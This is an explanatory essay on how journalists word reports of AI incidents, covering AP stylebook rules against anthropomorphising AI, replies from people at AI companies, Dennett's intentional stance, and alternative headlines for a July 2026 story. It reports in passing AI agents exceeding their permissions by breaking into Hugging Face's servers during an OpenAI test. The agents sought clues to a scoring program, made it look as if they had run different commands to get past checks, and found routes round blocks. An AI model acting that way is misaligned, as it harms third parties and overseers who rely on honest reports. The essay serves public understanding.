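(The cost of a break-in here means the loss beyond what a check would have cost.) The alarming headline prevents two break-ins and causes 38 unnecessary checks, which cost £380,000. It is therefore worth it only if a break-in costs more than £190,000, or 19 times as much as a check. In general, with *p* as the share of companies in danger, the alarming wording does better when:

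cost of a missed danger / cost of a false alarm > (1 − p) / p

With *p* at 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The formula does not include the size of the wording's effect, so if the alarming headline moved ten per cent of companies instead of four, more money would be at stake but the break-even point would be the same.

A cry-wolf effect, on which the tornado studies disagree, would change the result. Suppose companies grow a little weary after the alarming headline, and only 36 per cent check when the next, similar incident occurs. That drop exactly cancels the gain from the first headline. If the weariness lasts for two or more incidents, the alarming headline does more harm than good, even when break-ins are expensive.

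The formula also helps explain why arguments about "rogue" keep repeating themselves. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is human extinction will make the left-hand side enormous, and almost any alarm then looks justified. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million needs the left-hand side to exceed 999,999, and may doubt that a headline reduces the danger at all. Evidence about readers won't settle this disagreement, because it is about AI.

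The example varies only how alarming a headline is, but headline writers can also add useful details. Suppose a third headline mentions that the agents got out through a server for installing software. Companies could then tell whether the warning applied to them. If 44 per cent of the vulnerable companies checked and only 40 per cent of the safe ones did, this headline would prevent the same two break-ins without any extra unnecessary checks, so it would be better than the plain headline whatever a break-in cost.

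## Wording rules for reporters, and the dispute over them

Many newsrooms follow the stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency. On 23 September 2026, its editors posted a reminder on X that "artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand", and told journalists not to give them human characteristics. Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, collected the replies, including several from people who work at AI companies. On 23 July, ABC News' site had run an AP story under a headline about rogue models that "broke free", though ABC's editors may have written that headline.

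### What AP tells reporters

The rule dates from August 2023, when AP added a chapter on AI to its stylebook. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* announced that AP advised against giving AI human characteristics or using gendered pronouns for it, such as "she" for a chatbot. Garance Burke, the investigative reporter who led the work, told the Reuters Institute that coverage of these technologies needed "more journalistic rigour".

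The wording has become stricter since then. An older entry, AP Stylebook's *AI*, explains the rule by saying that AI systems "do not have thoughts or feelings", although they can seem to. The September post adds that they don't want or understand anything either. Mignon Fogarty, who writes about usage as Grammar Girl, says in PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules* that reporters shouldn't write, for example, that a program is "actually excited to help you". Hardly anyone would defend that sentence in a news story, but it is much harder to decide whether a reporter may write "The model wanted a higher score".

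*AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, a 22 October column by Anika Collier Navaroli in Columbia Journalism Review, includes AP's advice on what to write instead. AP says reporters should explain what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect. In its 2023 guidance, AP also told them to ask who makes money from the system and whether anyone regulates it, and not to quote company representatives on the power of their technology without checking their claims.

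AP's list is good advice for describing a product, but it leaves out what the system had permission to do, which matters when reporting an incident. Permission separates the attack on Hugging Face from an ordinary hacking test.

AP also uses some of the language it warns against. The May 2026 edition of its Stylebook adds an entry for "AI agent", which *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) describes as covering systems that "act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution". That description also fits human agents, such as travel agents. AP asks reporters to explain what the particular agent is for, which seems more useful than avoiding the term. In August, somebody asked AP to ban "hallucinate" as inaccurate and friendly to the industry. AP made no change but seemed willing to reconsider, according to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate'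 When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026).

AP made two other announcements around the same time that could be mistaken for revisions of the rule. The July changes reported in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) concern what AP's journalists may use AI for, such as translation and transcription. White's media round-up, *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026), lists another update on 19 October, but Navaroli still gave the September wording as AP's position three days later.

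Navaroli applies the rule to "going rogue" with a story about a child in her family who got onto a hotel's wi-fi by typing a surname and room number, a trick the child remembered from an earlier holiday. She writes that nobody would say the child had escaped containment, and that this was "just a child with good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation". The story makes the headlines look silly, but it is an odd argument against human comparisons, since Navaroli is herself comparing AI agents to a motivated child. The child was also a guest at the hotel, so a closer parallel would be a child who guessed strangers' room numbers.

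Her practical advice is to ask experts, including critics of the industry such as Bender and Eryk Salvaggio, who writes the Cybernetic Forests newsletter. That would help reporters avoid company language, but one who asked only critics would have heard little about how the July agents coordinated. Davis's opinion piece for the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, *AI needs a new vocabulary*, gives a different reason for caution, that attributing human motives and emotions to AI can make a threat look bigger than it is. The experiments so far give little support to this claim about readers.

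### From UNDERSTAND to "success condition"

The argument behind the rule dates to 1976, when the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", the flattering names that programmers gave to parts of their programs. In a passage quoted by Bender and Inie, he imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. Until he proves otherwise, this researcher is "merely begging the question", and he is the person most likely to be misled. McDermott advised giving the loop a meaningless label, G0034, and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

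McDermott also gave real examples, including the General Problem Solver, a celebrated 1950s program that mostly solved puzzles. He thought it would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

His complaint was about the burden of proof. "Until proven innocent" allows for a program that may one day be shown to deserve the name UNDERSTAND, whereas AP's sentence does not. A programmer who labelled the loop DOES-NOT-UNDERSTAND would also be assuming the answer without proof.

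Later critics objected to the name of the whole field rather than the names of program parts. Tech Policy Press' *Choosing Our Words Carefully* recounts an essay by Emily Tucker, who runs the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law, explaining why the centre would try to stop using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, offered substitutes for individual words, grouped by the human quality each word suggests. Their newsletter came out on 25 June, about four weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

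| What the usual term suggests | Usual term | Bender and Inie's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Hallucination | Undesirable output |
| Thinking | Goal | Success condition |
| Emotion | The model "struggles" | None, since there is no emotion to describe |
| Communication | Chatbot | Conversation simulator |
| Agency | AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |
| A human role | Tutor | A description of what the tool does |
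| A person's name | Claude | Anthropic's conversation simulator |

Bender and Inie admit that some of these are clunky. They think this is partly an advantage, because a writer who has to stop and rephrase also has to consider what the software does.

"Success condition" is the most useful of the new terms for describing the incidents of 2026. It reminds readers that somebody set the condition, and it suits reward hacking well. But it cannot always replace "goal", because the new vocabulary has no word for an intermediate goal, such as finding the phone number that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model was looking for.

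Replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output" loses the information that the output is false, because the new term also covers true outputs, such as somebody's real password. "Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" is not neutral, since Bender and Inie say they like it because the acronym sounds gross.

Even careful writers find it hard to avoid mental verbs. The Russian technology site iXBT, reporting on the dispute over AP's post, offered "the system correctly interprets the request and produces a result" as a neutral version of "the system understands the task", but "interprets" is also a mental verb.

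### The replies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Alan Rozenshtein, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, replied that he was "not sure a *style book* should be making such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Landymore writes that Rozenshtein "fumed", which seems a strong word for a reply that begins with "I'm not sure".

Rozenshtein has a point, because AP could have given the same instruction without making a metaphysical claim. Newspapers routinely tell reporters not to call a suspect a murderer before a conviction, which doesn't commit anyone to the suspect's innocence. AP could likewise have told reporters not to assert that AI systems understand anything, because nobody has established whether they do. The 2023 guidance had a milder form of the same fault. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, from the Washington privacy group EPIC, goes further and claims that generative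 AI "does not (and cannot)" feel, understand or intend.

People outside the AI industry also think the stylebook goes beyond its purpose. Racket News' *Don't Let Activists or Robots Choose Your Words* notes that the 2026 edition has nearly 500 pages, about ten times as many as the 1951 edition, and complains that it now rules on political questions. That complaint isn't about machine minds, but it reflects the same worry as Rozenshtein's, that a style rule can contain a hidden opinion.

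Henry Shevlin, a philosopher, objected that AP doesn't follow its own rule. An AP film review had described Optimus Prime, the robot hero of the *Transformers* films, as mourning and loving. "We routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment," he wrote, arguing that a style guide should distinguish between using a word and believing it literally applies. Landymore gives Shevlin's employer as Google DeepMind. AP's post prompted a Wisdom of Crowds debate on 12 October, *Is 'Super-Intelligence' Intelligent?*, and the notice for it lists him under Cambridge.

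The film is a poor example because Optimus Prime does mourn in the story, so a critic who reports this is describing the plot accurately. Shevlin's general claim is much stronger, because people say that a phone "thinks" it is in Paris or a satnav "wants" them to turn left, and nobody is misled. This is less obviously true of AI agents. People already disagree about whether these systems have minds, so some readers will take literally a word that the reporter meant loosely. AP is worried about that misreading, and Shevlin's defence of what the writer means doesn't rule it out.

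Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went furthest, writing that "AIs *clearly* think and understand." He argued that a definition of thinking is bad if it excludes a system that can solve a Millennium Problem on its own. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI says its models have solved one, but others dispute this.

If the proof is correct, Ball has a good argument, provided that thinking is something a system does, so that anything able to do enough of it counts as thinking. Bender and Inie reject that premise. In their view, even "the most flawless execution" of a task people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. Solving a harder problem would not settle the disagreement, since Ball would count the solution as thinking and they would count it as output. It would also not show whether a system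 feels anything, and Ball did not claim that it would.

Rozenshtein and Ball cannot both be fully right about the AP stylebook. If AP's "do not" is faulty because it is too confident about a metaphysical question, Ball's "clearly" is faulty for the same reason.

All three men work for companies that sell AI, which affects how much weight readers should give their authority. EPIC argues that developers play up the autonomy of their products to bring in revenue. Anthropic has also announced a ban, from November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*. That rule gives the company some stake in whether people think its models can suffer. But Shevlin's employer has no bearing on whether his distinction between using a word and believing it is sound, or on whether the film is a good example.

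### Romeo and the iron filings

Philosophers have a well-known defence of using goal words for machines. Daniel Dennett set it out from 1971 onwards, using the example of a chess computer. There are three ways to predict what it will do next:

- Work it out from the physics of its parts. Dennett called this the *physical stance*, and for a chess computer it is hopeless in practice.
- Assume that it works as its designers intended, as people do when they trust an alarm clock to ring. This is the *design stance*.
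- Treat it as a rational agent. Ask what it ought to want, given its purpose, and what it ought to believe, given its situation, and then expect it to do whatever serves those wants. This is the *intentional stance*.

Anyone who plays against a chess computer takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance, assuming that the computer wants to win and has noticed their exposed queen. Dennett considers such talk justified when it lets people make predictions they could not practically make otherwise. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't meet this condition, because people can already predict from its weight that it will stay there.

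Dennett also argued that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Other philosophers, notably John Searle, thought this left out something essential. Reporters can justify writing that an agent "tried" something without settling that dispute, because they need only the weaker claim that the word helps people predict what the agent does.

Dennett also did not think his theory excused companies for making chatbots that pass as people. In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, he called such programs "counterfeit people" and wanted severe penalties for those who make them.

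In 1890 the psychologist William James made a comparison that shows what to look for when something blocks an agent's way. He pointed out that iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. But filings blocked by a card press against it forever, whereas Romeo, blocked by a wall, climbs it or finds another way round.

An agent that only repeats a habit should behave like the filings, by sending the same request again and again or by giving up. If "it was trying to publish the package" is a good description of Mythos 5, the model should have done something else:

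1. switched to a different method when one failed;
2. picked methods that had little in common except that they led towards publication;
3. dropped the search once one of them worked;
4. never begun the search if somebody had given it a working account at the start.

Anthropic's record fits the first three. The model tried to get money for a phone number, then switched to an email provider that didn't ask for one, and went on to publish. Nobody has reported a test of the fourth, though running one would take little effort. The Medicare agent also behaved more like Romeo than the filings, since it got round a block.

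The stance also helps a reporter decide which goal to attribute to an agent. If the agents at OpenAI had wanted to break free, they would probably have used their internet access to get away, for example by copying themselves to computers that OpenAI didn't control. Instead, they used it mainly to look for clues about a scoring program. "They wanted a better score" predicts this much better than "they wanted to escape", so Dennett's test would let a reporter write the first but not the second, while AP's rule forbids both.

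The first weakness is that a reporter nearly always knows the outcome before choosing the goal, and can easily find a goal that fits. The second is that one can rescue a failed prediction by adding another belief or desire. The Anthropic model that stopped when it realised its target was real did not act as if it wanted the flag above all else. One could say that it also wanted to leave strangers alone. This may be true, but it means little unless the same model also stops in other cases. A goal word is better supported when it fits many agents, or the same agent when it is blocked in several different ways, than when it fits one anecdote.

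### Feelings, goals and moral character

AP's rule covers several kinds of word that need quite different evidence.

| Kind of word | Examples | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Frustrated, excited, afraid | Evidence that the system has experiences, for which there is no agreed test |
| Goals and plans | Tried, sought, planned, expected | Behaviour that the word helps to predict |
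| Moral character | Rogue, brave, treacherous | Evidence that it knew a rule, could have kept to it and broke it for ends of its own |

Some words belong in two rows. "Deceived" can simply mean that an agent produced false information to get past a check, which the July logs record many times. It can also mean that the agent was dishonest, a judgement of character. A reporter can avoid the ambiguity by describing the act, for example by writing that an agent made it look as if it had run a different command.

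Supporters of AP's rule want to prevent more than one kind of harm. Bender and Inie worry about users who treat a chatbot as a friend or therapist, which they say is especially dangerous for people prone to delusions. Avoiding words for feelings would help with that. Bender, Inie and Navaroli also want companies to answer for their products. Avoiding words for moral character would serve that aim, because those words shift blame to the machine. Neither aim requires a ban on "tried". "OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a test that OpenAI was running" still presents the company as responsible.

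Critics of AP's wording rules mostly need the words for goals and plans. Ball defended "think" and "understand", and Shevlin defended "understands". Safety researchers need these words even more, since an agent that keeps looking for ways round a block calls for different precautions from one that fails at random. A security team might restart the program if a report said only "unexpected output", but would check for other ways round the block if it said "it tried four routes and found a fifth". None of the quoted critics defends telling readers that an AI system is frightened or wicked.

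The two sides are therefore closer than the replies on X suggest. AP could tell reporters not to attribute feelings or moral character to AI, but allow words for goals when the reporter also describes the behaviour behind them. Presumably, Ball would still object to the sentence about thinking, and Bender and Inie would still object to the word "goal".

### One headline, three ways

The AP story of 23 July makes a good test. Its headline on ABC News was "OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control". These alternatives use only facts that were public by then:

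- **Mechanical:** Software in OpenAI test ran commands on Hugging Face servers without permission
- **Functional:** OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while trying to pass security test
- **Company as subject:** OpenAI turned off safeguards for AI test that ended in Hugging Face break-in

| | Original | Mechanical | Functional | Company as subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Models | Software, or perhaps someone using it | Models | OpenAI turned off safeguards, but nobody breaks in |
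| What was permitted? | Unclear, though "rogue" suggests a broken rule | Not this | Unclear, since hacking may have been part of the test | Unclear |
| What happened? | An escape, with no mention of a break-in | Commands ran on another company's servers | A break-in, with a purpose | A break-in |
| Who was harmed? | Not stated | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| What is unknown? | Not stated, but "OpenAI says" gives the source | Not stated | Not stated, and the motive appears as fact | Not stated, and the cause seems settled |

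Only the mechanical headline would satisfy both AP and, more or less, Bender and Inie, but it is also the one readers are most likely to skip. It could describe a backup program with a wrong address in its settings, and readers wouldn't guess from it that the software had got past several obstacles.

The functional headline restores this by giving the purpose, which breaks AP's rule on a strict reading. It omits the people at OpenAI. "Security test" could also lead readers to think that Hugging Face had agreed to take part.

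The company headline names a decision somebody made. But it suggests that the missing safeguards caused the break-in, although the agents got out through a flaw in a server. Because no AI system does anything in this version, a reader might also imagine that human hackers took advantage while the safeguards were down.

No headline of a dozen words has room for what is unknown, so that has to go in the first paragraph. A reporter could have written this on 23 July:

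> AI models made by OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. OpenAI's staff had switched off some safeguards for the test, but the company had not authorised the break-in. OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It has not released its records, so outsiders cannot yet check that explanation.

It answers all five questions in 56 words. The only word in it that describes a human trait is "hyperfocused", which is quoted from OpenAI.
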